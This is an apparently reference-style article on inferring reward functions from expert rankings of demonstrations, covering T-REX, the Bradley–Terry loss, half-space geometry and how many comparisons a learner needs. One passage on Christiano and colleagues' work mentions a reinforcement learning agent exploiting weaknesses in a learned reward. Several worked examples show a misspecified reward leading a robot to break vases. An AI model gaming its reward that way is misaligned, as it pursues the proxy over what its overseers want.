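# Learning reward functions from demonstrations ranked by an expert

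## Learning from an expert who can rank behaviour but cannot score it

Reward learning from ranked demonstrations is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a person's goal from how they rank attempts at a task. An expert watches several attempts and ranks them from worst to best. A program then searches for a scoring rule that gives better attempts more points, and a robot or software agent practises until it earns as many points as it can. The methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by numerical feedback. For many tasks nobody knows how to write down a rule for that feedback, but a program can learn one from a ranking.

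Many reward functions produce the same ranking, and an agent trained on the wrong one may become very good at something the expert never asked for. The main question about the method is therefore when the inferred goal matches the expert's.

### States, rewards and returns

A robot that carries a full cup of coffee from a kitchen to a desk can serve as an example. Its *state* at any moment is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as where the robot is, how fast it is moving and how full the cup is. An *action* is what the robot does in that state, such as speeding up or turning left. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. A *trajectory* is a record of the states in one attempt, in order, along with the actions if they were logged. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that someone shows to the learner as an example,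 good or bad.

A *reward function* r gives each state or step a number. The *return* of a trajectory τ that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is the total

J(τ) = r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. The return of a policy is the average return of the trajectories it produces. Researchers call the states, actions, rewards and discount factor, together with the probabilities that link one state to the next, a Markov decision process.

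Suppose the robot loses 1 point for every second on the way, loses 5 more in any second in which coffee spills, and gains 20 on arrival. A hasty trip with one spill might earn −1, −6, −1 and +20, a return of 12. A careful trip that takes six seconds earns −1 for each second and then +20, a return of 14. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, however, the hasty trip has the higher return, about 7.4 compared with about 5.9, so the goal depends on the discount factor as well as the points.

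### The task

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, state the problem as follows. The learner receives m trajectories in order, τ₁ ≺ τ₂ ≺ … ≺ τₘ, where ≺ means "is worse than". No rewards come with them, and the learner does not need to see the actions. It must find a reward function r̂ such that

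J(τᵢ | r̂) < J(τⱼ | r̂) whenever τᵢ ≺ τⱼ,

and then a policy π̂ whose expected return under r̂ is as large as possible. The first half is a classification problem: for each pair, predict which trajectory the expert put higher. It needs no robot and no simulator. The second half is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Success is measured by the *true reward* r\*, the function that expresses what the expert wants, not by the *learned reward* r̂. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, say that a policy extrapolates beyond the best demonstration if its expected return under r\* exceeds that of every trajectory the learner saw. In practice, nobody can compute either return because r\* is unknown.

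The method also assumes that the expert's ranking reflects some reward function. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) define this precisely in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A reward function *generates* a person's preferences if the person prefers one stretch of behaviour to another whenever the first has the higher total reward.

### Why the expert has no numbers to give

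A robot's reward function has to take the robot's sensor readings as input, which makes it hard to write for tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, the examples Christiano and colleagues use. Most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but hardly anyone could define one in terms of camera pixels and joint angles. A simple formula that approximates the goal may reward behaviour that doesn't satisfy the person who wrote it.

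Some experts know what they care about but cannot say how much each thing matters. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of driving, where a driver balances several goals at once and would struggle to specify how to weigh them against each other. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) addresses swarm robotics, where the desired behaviour belongs to the swarm as a whole and the expert usually does not know what any single robot should do to produce it.

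A carefully written reward formula can still match human judgement poorly. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) compared hand-written rewards for drone stunts with human judgement and found that the two agreed 60.7% of the time. Choosing between two flights at random would give about 50% agreement.

An expert's ranking of several attempts is less fragile than a mark out of ten for each one. In *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016) note that judges are inconsistent and biased, and that the scale forces them to round. A judge's scale can also drift. Someone who gives the first decent coffee trip an 8 has little room left for a much better one, and may mark more harshly by Friday than on Monday. Marks of 3, 5 and 9 put three trips in the same order as marks of 6, 7 and 7.5, and a side-by-side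 comparison on Friday requires no memory of Monday's scale. Christiano and colleagues found that people in some domains gave comparisons more easily than absolute scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

Scores have some advantages, though. El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016) point out in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a score compares a trajectory with all the others at once. Twenty trajectories need twenty scores, but they form 190 pairs, and even an efficient sorting procedure may need about sixty comparisons. Scores also give some information about how much better one attempt was than another, which a ranking leaves out.

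An expert's ranking or score applies to a whole trajectory, while a reward applies to a single moment in it, so the learner still has to work out which moments made the attempt good or bad. El Asri and colleagues warn against simply using the score as the reward at the final state, since very different trajectories can end in the same state with similar scores.

### The expert as demonstrator and the expert as ranker

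Being unable to score a task is different from being unable to perform it. Someone steering a robot with a joystick may know exactly how it should deliver coffee and still spill it. Brown, Goo and Niekum mention people who do a task well themselves but struggle to move a robot's arm by hand or steer it from a distance, and people who lack the precision or timing, or who have a physical impairment. Christiano and colleagues add the case of robots with many joints and bodies quite unlike a human's, which almost nobody could steer well. The reverse must happen too, as when a waiter who never spills coffee has no settled view on which of two clumsy robot deliveries was worse.

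The expert can act as a demonstrator, who produces trajectories, or as a ranker, who orders them and need not have produced any of them. In Brown and colleagues' setting, one person can do both, and needs only an internal goal and some way of ordering the attempts. El Asri and colleagues let any policy generate the trajectories, so an expert can mark the logs of a system already in use. In the work of Akrour and colleagues and of Christiano and colleagues, the learner produces the behaviour and the human only judges it.

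Burchfiel and colleagues describe their method as needing a near-optimal scorer instead of the near-optimal demonstrator that ordinary methods need. This helps wherever judging is easier than doing, but the expert must still judge well. When one person demonstrates and another ranks, the ranking reflects the ranker's goal, and the demonstrator's skill and habits determine only which behaviours there are to compare. The result then depends on the ranker judging sincerely by the goal the learner is meant to pursue.

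### What unranked demonstrations leave out

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour alone. Ng and Russell introduced it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. It can work very well when the demonstrators are good at the task. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Google Maps improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24% after learning route preferences from 110 million trips by travellers, who presumably choose their own routes fairly competently.

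Suppose the person steering the coffee robot bumps the door sill on every trip and spills a little. A learner that assumes the behaviour is near-optimal has to find a reward under which bumping the sill is good, or at least harmless, so the robot it trains will bump the sill too. Brown and colleagues describe such methods as looking for a reward that "justifies" the demonstrations. Maximum entropy methods, which treat good actions as merely more likely than bad ones, can explain an occasional slip as chance. They are much less able to correct for a fault that recurs on every trip, because it looks just like a preference. Brown and colleagues argue that the result remains tied to the demonstrator's performance.

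Given a ranking, the learner looks for a reward that explains the order. If the expert ranks trips with smaller spills higher, a reward that penalizes spilled coffee fits, and the best policy under that reward may spill nothing, even though every demonstration spilled some. The learner can then outperform everyone who taught it, provided it has identified the spill as the reason for the ranking, and not something else that happened to differ between the trips.

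Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. If every state has a reward of zero, every policy earns zero, so the demonstrator's policy is among the best. The reward that is zero everywhere is therefore always a solution, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Designers of inverse reinforcement learning algorithms add a principle for choosing among the candidate rewards. Ng and Russell, as Rawat and Rust recount, asked for a reward under which the expert beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The demonstrations do not support that principle over any other.

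A single strict preference rules out the zero reward, because it requires one return to be larger than another, and a zero reward makes all returns equal. Brown, Goo and Niekum say the same of any constant reward, which is true when the trajectories are equally long. If their lengths differ, a constant penalty per second reproduces any ranking that places faster trajectories above slower ones, and the learner may infer that the expert cares only about speed.

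Brown, Goo and Niekum also prove that a reward can make the expert's policy the best one and still give equal returns to two other policies whose returns under the true reward are far apart. Such a reward can rate the perfect coffee trip highest but rate losing a few drops the same as dropping the cup. A robot that cannot yet make the perfect trip mainly needs a reward that distinguishes between those two outcomes.

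### From ranked policies to ranked demonstrations

In Akrour and colleagues' 2011 method, the robot demonstrated a policy, the expert ranked it against earlier ones, the learner updated its estimate of what the expert valued, and the robot used that estimate to find the next policy to demonstrate. The robot had no simulator or ready-made description of its surroundings, so the learner grouped its raw sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each policy by the share of time it spent in each cluster. A weighted sum of those shares had to reproduce the expert's ranking. Human patience limited the number of rankings to between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) chose demonstrations to make each answer more useful, and needed only a couple of dozen rankings on two simulated problems, one of them cancer treatment.

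These methods estimated the expert's values in order to find a good policy. In *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012) aimed to learn the reward function itself. They had dialogues with ratings, but ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could not use the ratings because it treats all examples as equally good. They therefore converted the ratings into pairwise preferences and estimated a reward function from those.

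In 2016, El Asri and colleagues and Burchfiel and colleagues both used the expert's ratings as numbers. They treated each score as a noisy estimate of the trajectory's return and used linear regression to learn the reward as a weighted sum of known state features. El Asri and colleagues show that, if this assumption about scores holds, the squared error of the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, for d features and n scored trajectories. In Burchfiel and colleagues' navigation task over satellite images, 30 random trajectories scored on a five-point scale were enough for the learner's policy to achieve, on average, more than 0.8 of the best possible value. However, their expert was a program that added errors to the true return, so the experiment shows that the method tolerates noise but does not test whether people score by adding up rewards.

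Christiano and colleagues applied comparisons to much larger problems in 2017. They trained a neural network as the reward function while the agent was still practising, using people's comparisons of pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. People typically took three to five seconds to answer. Between 15 minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough for most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games they tried. About an hour taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which they saw no obvious way to write a reward by hand. Asking during training also kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward, but it required a person to be on call. The T-REX algorithm, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, removed that requirement by learning from one set of demonstrations that the expert ranks beforehand.

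Most later methods keep the 2017 formulation and change how they choose the questions or train the policy, according to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026). Some revise the model of preference itself. Merk and colleagues built a learner that tracked its uncertainty about each reward. In simulation, their drone reached 88.4% of the performance of training directly on a hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for a standard preference method. A real 220-gram drone then flew the loops.

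To learn from a ranking, a practitioner first collects trajectories. These need to differ in the ways the expert cares about, because a ranking of near-identical attempts provides little information. The expert ranks them, and the learner fits a reward function to the ranking. The practitioner then checks whether the expert ranked sincerely, could see what mattered, and judged the trajectories by total reward. Finally, the practitioner tests the learned reward and the resulting policy on behaviour that wasn't used in the fitting.

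## What a ranking says about the reward

Different reward functions can fit the same ranking, and how much they can differ depends on which trajectories the expert compared. The geometry is simplest when the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, measurable quantities such as the number of parcels a robot has delivered or vases it has broken. The designer picks the features, and the learner finds the weights.

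### Each comparison as a half-space

Let φ(s) be the list of feature values in state s and w the list of weights. The reward is r(s) = w · φ(s), where the dot means that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. The return then has the same form:

J(τ) = w · Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) = φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + …

Φ(τ) lists the trajectory's feature totals, with later states discounted as usual. If the expert puts τⱼ above τᵢ, the true weights must satisfy

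w · (Φ(τⱼ) − Φ(τᵢ)) > 0.

Each possible w is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The points that satisfy the inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin and form a *half-space*. With two features the boundary is a line, and with three it is a plane. The weights that fit a whole ranking are those that lie in all of its half-spaces. Multiplying w by a positive number changes no comparison, so only the direction of w matters.

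Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of p for each parcel it delivers and a penalty of v for each vase it breaks, with no discounting. An expert watches four trips and ranks them A, C, B, D, from best to worst.

| Trip, best first | Parcels delivered | Vases broken | Return if a vase costs 3 parcels | Return if a vase costs 6 parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
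| B | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| D | 5 | 3 | −4 | −13 |

It is enough to look at neighbours in the ranking, because the other comparisons follow from them:

- A above C means 3p > 2p, so p > 0. Parcels are good.
- C above B means 2p > 4p − v, so v > 2p. A vase costs more than two parcels.
- B above D means 4p − v > 5p − 3v, so v > p/2. This adds nothing, since v > 2p already implies it.

The ranking therefore establishes only that delivering parcels has positive value and that breaking a vase outweighs delivering two parcels. As the table shows, penalties of 3 and 6 per vase both reproduce the expert's order exactly, but they lead to different decisions about whether the robot should break one vase to deliver four more parcels. Doing so would gain the robot 1 if the penalty is 3 and lose it 2 if the penalty is 6.

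The expert can settle that disagreement by ranking C against a fifth trip, E, with six parcels delivered and one vase broken. E has four more delivered parcels and one more broken vase than C. If the expert ranks E above C, the penalty for a broken vase is smaller than the reward for delivering four parcels, and if the expert ranks C higher, the penalty is larger.

More generally, comparing two trips that differ in both features tests whether the penalty per vase, measured in parcels, is above or below a single value, which is the difference in parcels divided by the difference in vases. The original ranking tested values of 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 2, and the penalty was higher each time. Another hundred trips that test values below 2 would not narrow the range of possible penalties.

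### What an optimal demonstration hides

In their 2019 paper on automatically ranked demonstrations, Brown and colleagues use this geometry to compare a ranking with a demonstration of perfect behaviour. Their Proposition 1 states that an optimal demonstration can hide a large difference between two worse policies. They support it with an example in which a robot makes a single choice among three actions. Action a leads to the best outcome, c to a worse one, and b to one that can be arbitrarily worse than c's. An expert who demonstrates the best behaviour picks a, which doesn't reveal the difference between b and c.

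If an expert only chooses a over b and c, a learner can explain the choice with a reward of 1 for the outcome of a and 0 for the other two. If the expert also ranks c above b, this reward no longer fits, because the learned reward must be higher for c than for b.

The ranking shows which of the two outcomes is worse, but not by how much. A learned reward of 0.01 for c and 0 for b fits the ranking even if the true gap is a thousand. To reveal the size of the gap, the expert has to compare trajectories that trade it off against something else, as E and C trade off parcels against a vase.

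The example comes from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019). Castro and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulated room of 16 by 16 squares, where the even rows were clearly better places to be than the odd rows, but this couldn't be inferred from the optimal policy. They gave their learner four ranks of behaviour, from the optimal policy down to one that kept to the odd rows and went the wrong way along them. The learned reward favoured the even rows, and the resulting policy did at least 20% better than one learned from the optimal behaviour alone with Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm.

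More generally, Proposition 2 shows that a total ranking of all policies never leaves the reward more ambiguous than knowing only the optimal policy. Brown and colleagues measure ambiguity as the volume of the set of weights w that fit the data, with the length of w capped at 1 to keep the volume finite. Knowing that a policy is optimal restricts w to one half-space for each alternative, since the optimal policy must do at least as well as every other. A total ranking includes those constraints and adds more from comparisons among the alternatives, which can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged.

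The volume is a rough measure because it depends on the units of the features. In the delivery example, the ranking A, C, B, D leaves a wedge of about 27 degrees, or 7.4% of all directions. If the designer counts vases by the dozen, the same ranking leaves only 0.7%.

### Why a few poor demonstrations carry no such guarantee

Proposition 2 requires a ranking of everything the robot could do, and real rankings cover a handful of attempts. Suppose that A to E are the only possible trips and that a vase really costs 3.5 parcels. A is then the best trip, and the three kinds of evidence compare as follows:

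- Knowing only that A is optimal shows that a vase costs more than 3 parcels, because A must beat E.
- The full ranking A, E, C, B, D shows that it costs between 3 and 4.
- The ranking A, C, B, D shows only that it costs more than 2.

The learner can infer less about the reward from the ranking of four trips than from the single optimal demonstration, even though the ranking includes that demonstration. If a demonstration is optimal, it is at least as good as every alternative, including those the expert never watched.

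A ranking of only poor attempts can constrain the reward much less. If the expert ranks only C, B and D, in that order, the learner cannot tell that parcels are good. A reward that ignores parcels and penalises broken vases fits this ranking perfectly, and a robot that never leaves the depot maximises that reward.

Adding a perfect demonstration to the ranking doesn't necessarily help either. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) construct a case with three actions, the first of which is best. One demonstrator always takes the first action, two almost always take the second and only rarely the first, and one always takes the third. The data correctly rank each of the other demonstrators above the one who takes the third action, but don't show how the first action compares with the second. The usual fitting rule for rankings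 then gives all of the reward to the second action and none to the first, mainly because two comparisons favour the second action and only one favours the first. An agent trained on that reward takes the second action, even though its data include a perfect demonstration.

Poor demonstrations can also work well without a ranking. Kim and colleagues instead use an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum, which, like a ranking, restricts the possible rewards. They tested this in a grid with 20 shortcuts, using poor demonstrators who each knew how to use only one. They measured how far the truly optimal policy's return fell below the best possible return, with both calculated under the learned reward. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20, who together covered every shortcut. For a maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

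### How quickly random comparisons narrow the choice

Brown and colleagues also estimate how many comparisons a learner needs. According to their Corollary 1, removing x% of the reward ambiguity takes log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) random half-space constraints. Each comparison would then halve the set of possible rewards, so k comparisons would leave 1/2ᵏ of it. Seven would remove about 99% of the set, and ten about 99.9%.

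This reference's own calculation for two features gives a much slower rate. It assumes that the difference in feature totals between the two trajectories is equally likely to point in any direction, and that the expert always answers correctly. A comparison eliminates a wrong reward if the boundary line separates its weights from the true weights. The line is equally likely to have any orientation over a range of 180 degrees, so if the angle between the two sets of weights is θ, this happens with probability u = θ/180°. The wrong reward therefore survives k independent comparisons with probability (1 − u)ᵏ.

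If all directions count equally, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected share of rewards left is the average survival probability:

∫₀¹ (1 − u)ᵏ du = 1/(k + 1).

| Random comparisons | Share left according to Corollary 1 | Expected share left with two features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 99 | practically 0 | 1% |

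Ten random comparisons leave about 9% of the possible rewards, nearly a hundred times as much as the corollary predicts. Removing 99% of them takes 99 comparisons, while the corollary predicts 7.

The error is in the proof, where Brown and colleagues assume that wrong rewards are spread uniformly across the half-spaces, so that the same number of half-spaces eliminates each wrong reward. They reuse this assumption at every step, which implies that a wrong reward that has survived nine comparisons still has a 50% chance of failing the tenth.

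Some wrong rewards are much easier to eliminate than others. Each comparison has a 50% chance of eliminating a reward 90 degrees from the true one, so about one in a thousand of these remain after ten comparisons. For a reward at 18 degrees the chance is only 10%, and 35% of these remain. The early comparisons remove most of the badly wrong rewards, and those left are close to the true reward and rarely rank two demonstrations differently. On average, the first comparison removes half of the set, the second removes a third of what is left, and the tenth removes an eleventh.

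The corollary also fails with more features. If a random comparison eliminates half of the wrong rewards on average, but some rewards are easier to eliminate than others, the expected share left after k ≥ 2 comparisons is always greater than 1/2ᵏ. With three features and uniformly random directions, ten comparisons leave about 3.5% of the wrong rewards on average.

The slower rate agrees with a standard result in learning theory. Each comparison supplies a difference vector, Φ(τⱼ) − Φ(τᵢ), and the expert's answer shows which side of a boundary through the origin it lies on. Finding w is therefore the same problem as learning a *linear separator*, a flat boundary between two classes of points. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, studied this problem for a broad family of distributions that includes the bell curve. Let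 d be the number of features, ε the acceptable rate of wrong predictions on new examples and δ the acceptable chance of failing to reach that rate. With random examples, the number of answers the learner needs is proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε.

They prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% therefore takes about a hundred times as many random comparisons.

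Random comparisons are also inefficient when a learner only needs the order of a fixed set of objects. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, considered n objects at known positions in a d-dimensional space, which an expert ranks by their distance from an unknown ideal point. They show that this model also covers ranking by a weighted sum. With random comparisons, the learner needs almost all of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs to determine the order with reasonable confidence. For a hundred trajectories, it needs nearly all of the 4,950 pairs.

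### Comparisons chosen to split what remains

A learner that chooses its comparisons can achieve the rate in Corollary 1. After the ranking A, C, B, D, the remaining weights form a wedge. If the learner asks about two trips whose boundary runs through the middle of that wedge, half of the remaining rewards predict one answer and half predict the other, so either answer eliminates half of them, wherever in the wedge the true reward lies. If the learner finds such a pair every time, k comparisons leave exactly 1/2ᵏ of the rewards. Comparing E with C comes close, dividing the wedge into parts of 47% and 53%.

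Once the wedge is narrow, a random boundary usually misses it, and the learner could have predicted the expert's answer. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm therefore takes the objects one at a time and asks only about pairs whose order doesn't already follow from earlier answers. When the kth object arrives, the chance that any particular comparison with it is still undecided is about 1/k². The algorithm asks a number of questions proportional to d log n on average.

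For linear separators, Balcan and Long prove that a learner that chooses its questions needs only about

(d + log(1/δ) + log log(1/ε)) × log(1/ε)

answers, up to a constant factor. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% now roughly doubles the number of questions instead of multiplying it by a hundred. Their learner asks about examples close to its current boundary, which in terms of rewards are pairs of trajectories whose returns it predicts to be almost equal.

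According to *Average-case Complexity of Teaching Convex Polytopes via Halfspace Queries* (2020), a teacher who already knows the ranking can convey it with a number of comparisons proportional to d on average, without the factor of log n. For instance, if a vase is worth 3.5 parcels, two comparisons that test values of 3.4 and 3.6 are enough to show that its worth lies between them.

The choice of comparisons also affects which goals a learner can achieve at all. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, distinguish between predicting an expert's answers and recovering the weights behind them. When the expert makes no mistakes, a learner can efficiently learn to predict answers from pairs drawn at random from any distribution, but it may never recover the weights, however many pairs it sees. Suppose the learner knows that delivering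 parcels is good and breaking vases is bad, and in every pair one trip delivers more parcels and breaks fewer vases. The expert always prefers that trip, however bad it is to break a vase, so the learner can predict every answer without knowing how many parcels would make up for a broken vase.

Ge and colleagues show that if the learner can construct any pair, it can find the weights by binary search, one dimension at a time. With m features, this takes a number of questions proportional to m log(√m/ε), where ε is now the acceptable error in the weights.

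That is a strong condition, because somebody has to produce two trajectories with the right difference in their features, and a learner that receives one fixed set of ranked demonstrations has no way to obtain them. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample random half-space constraints on the true reward in practice either. Their method gets varied trajectories by adding noise to an imitation of the demonstrator.

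### Informative questions can be hard to answer

A comparison that splits the remaining rewards evenly may be very hard for the expert to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with possible speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second. To divide that range in half, the robot would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, and most people couldn't tell the difference.

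They found a more basic fault in a popular method, which chooses the question expected to remove the most volume, allowing for human error. Under this rule, showing the person two identical trajectories is an optimal question. The person picks either one with probability 1/2, whatever the true reward, so the answer is calculated to remove half of the volume even though it contains no information. The method had worked in practice only because its search procedure usually failed to find this optimum.

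Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the greatest expected information gain. This favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict but the person can give confidently. The robot learned faster in simulations, and participants in a study with a real robot found the questions easier.

A question can be both informative and easy to answer. Suppose that in the delivery example one broken vase offsets 4.1 parcels. C then beats E by only 0.1 parcels, and the expert could easily rank them in the wrong order. Comparing 60 parcels and 10 broken vases with 20 parcels and none tests the same threshold of 4 parcels per vase, but the gap is ten times as large. The boundary depends only on the direction of the difference between the two trajectories, while the ease of the comparison also depends on the size of that difference.

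*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends strict half-space cuts to rewards represented by neural networks, where the boundaries are curved. Its learner asks only about pairs on which the remaining rewards disagree, so every answer eliminates some of them, though not necessarily half. If all the answers are correct, the number of questions it needs grows roughly with log(1/ε), but a single false answer permanently eliminates the true reward.

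To guard against this, Xie and colleagues collect answers in batches and assume a maximum number of mistakes in each. They rule out a reward only if it conflicts with more answers than that. For example, if they assume at most two mistakes in a batch of ten, they keep a reward that matches eight answers. This keeps the true reward as long as the assumed maximum is high enough, but allowing for mistakes also keeps more of the wrong rewards.

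## Fitting a reward function to ranked demonstrations

Most methods choose a reward function by calculating how badly a candidate fits the ranking, then adjusting it in small steps to improve the fit.

### From returns to probabilities

The usual measure of fit comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. It converts the returns of two trajectories under a reward r̂ into the probability that the expert prefers τⱼ to τᵢ:

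P(τᵢ ≺ τⱼ) = exp J(τⱼ | r̂) / (exp J(τᵢ | r̂) + exp J(τⱼ | r̂))

The probability depends only on the difference between the returns. If they are equal, it is 50%, and each extra point in favour of τⱼ multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Suppose the learner tries a reward of 1 per parcel and −3 per vase in the delivery example. Trips A, C, B and D then have returns of 3, 2, 1 and −4. The model gives a 73% probability that the expert ranks A above C, 88% for A above B, and 99.9% for A above D.

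The *cross-entropy loss* adds up how surprising the expert's actual choices are under these probabilities:

L = − Σ log P(τᵢ ≺ τⱼ), summed over all pairs in which the expert ranked τⱼ higher.

A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the loss, a 50/50 prediction adds log 2 (about 0.69), and a confident wrong prediction adds roughly the difference between the two returns. Learning the reward therefore amounts to logistic regression, a standard classification method, applied to differences in return.

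Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) point out in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* that if the total loss is below log 2, the reward puts every compared pair in the right order, because a single pair in the wrong order would add at least log 2. A higher loss doesn't prove that any pair is in the wrong order. For example, the reward of 1 and −3 orders all six pairs of the four trips correctly but has a loss of 0.76.

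### The fit to a consistent ranking

The learner can reduce that loss without changing the order of the trips. Doubling the weights to 2 and −6 lowers it to 0.27, and multiplying the original weights by ten lowers it to about 0.0001, because every probability moves closer to 100%.

Nothing in the loss stops this growth. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that whenever some set of weights reproduces all the comparisons, this process drives the loss towards zero and the weights towards infinity.

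The direction of the weights, which determines the robot's goal, does settle down. It tends to the *largest-margin* solution, the direction of the smallest weights w that satisfy

w · (Φ(τⱼ) − Φ(τᵢ)) ≥ 1 for every pair in which the expert prefers τⱼ.

As the weights grow, a pair's contribution to the loss shrinks exponentially with the gap between its two returns. Almost all of the remaining loss then comes from the pairs with the smallest gaps, so gradient descent mainly widens those gaps.

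For the four trips, with a reward of p per parcel and a penalty of v per vase, two of the six conditions decide the result:

- A above C requires p ≥ 1.
- C above B requires v − 2p ≥ 1.

The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are p = 1 and v = 3, which also satisfy the other four. The fit therefore tends to one point per parcel and minus three per vase.

The expert's ranking established only that a vase counts for more than two parcels. The figure of three comes from the fitting rule and from which trips were in the data. If trip A had delivered four parcels instead of three, the same ranking would lead to p = ½ and v = 2, so a vase would count for as much as four parcels even though the expert's opinion of vases had not changed.

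Suppose one broken vase should actually cancel out six delivered parcels. The learned reward still reproduces the ranking perfectly, but it gives trip E, which has six parcels and one broken vase, a return of 3, and trip C a return of only 2. A robot trained on this reward would wrongly break a vase to deliver four more parcels. Longer training on the same trips would not correct the error, which doesn't show up in the loss as it approaches zero.

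One more comparison corrects it if the expert ranks C above E. The weights must then also satisfy v − 4p ≥ 1, and the fit changes to one point per parcel and minus five per vase. C now has a return of 2 and E a return of 1, so the robot leaves the vase alone. It would still make mistakes on closer choices, such as breaking two vases to deliver eleven more parcels, which gains 1 under the learned reward but loses 1 under the true one. If the expert had ranked E above C, the fit would have stayed at minus three per vase.

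Training approaches the largest margin slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance from it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps. For the four trips and a step size of 0.1, their formula puts the penalty for a vase at about 3.17 parcels after ten thousand steps and 3.07 after ten million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise describes the late stage of training as one in which the weights mostly grow and their direction changes only slowly.

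The theorem covers gradient descent on weighted sums of features. Soudry and colleagues warn that Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight, can lead to a different solution. Limits on the reward can also change the solution. In the three-action counterexample by Kim and colleagues, the rewards cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and the fit gives all the reward to the second-best action. The weights cannot grow under that limit, so two identical comparisons have twice the influence of one. Without the limit, gradient descent would tend to rate the best and second-best actions equally, however often a comparison was repeated.

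### T-REX step by step

T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation, applies the same loss to neural networks that take a robot's state or a game's screen as input. Brown and colleagues designed it in 2019 to work with as few as nine demonstrations. It has five steps:

1. **Draw a pair.** The program picks two demonstrations at random and looks up which of them the expert ranked higher. Twelve demonstrations form only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network.
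2. **Cut out shorter pieces.** It takes a piece of equal length from each demonstration and labels the piece from the higher-ranked one as better. In the robot tasks, the pieces were 50 steps long and came from trajectories of 1,000 steps. In the video games they were 50 to 100 observations long. This gave 5,000 labelled pairs for each robot task and 6,000 for most games.
3. **Add up the predicted rewards.** The network predicts a reward for every observation in a piece. The program adds these up without discounting, puts the two sums into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the network to reduce the loss.
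4. **Combine several networks.** For the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues trained an ensemble of five networks, each on different random pairs, to limit overfitting. They divided each network's output by its standard deviation, since its scale is arbitrary, and used the average as the reward.
5. **Train the agent.** A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), searches for a policy with a high return under the learned reward. In the games the agent practised for 50 million frames.

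The designers also supplied some knowledge of their own. In the robot tasks, they added a fixed penalty for heavy motor use, though this alone did not make the robots move forward. In the games, they covered the score and the number of lives on the screen, because a network that could see the score might simply learn to read it.

### What the inherited labels get wrong

A piece of a good trajectory can be worse than a piece of a bad one. The expert ranked trip B above trip D because D broke three vases and B broke only one. If the program happens to compare the moment when B breaks its vase with a moment when D safely delivers a parcel, it labels the breakage as better.

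Such errors can change the result completely instead of averaging out over thousands of pairs. Suppose all four delivery trips take equally long, and the program divides each into ten pieces with at most one event in each. It then compares every piece of the higher-ranked trip with every piece of the lower-ranked one, for all six pairs of trips. In 241 of these 600 comparisons, one piece contains a delivery and the other contains nothing. The program labels the empty piece as better in 174 of them, because trips D and B delivered the most parcels but ranked lowest.

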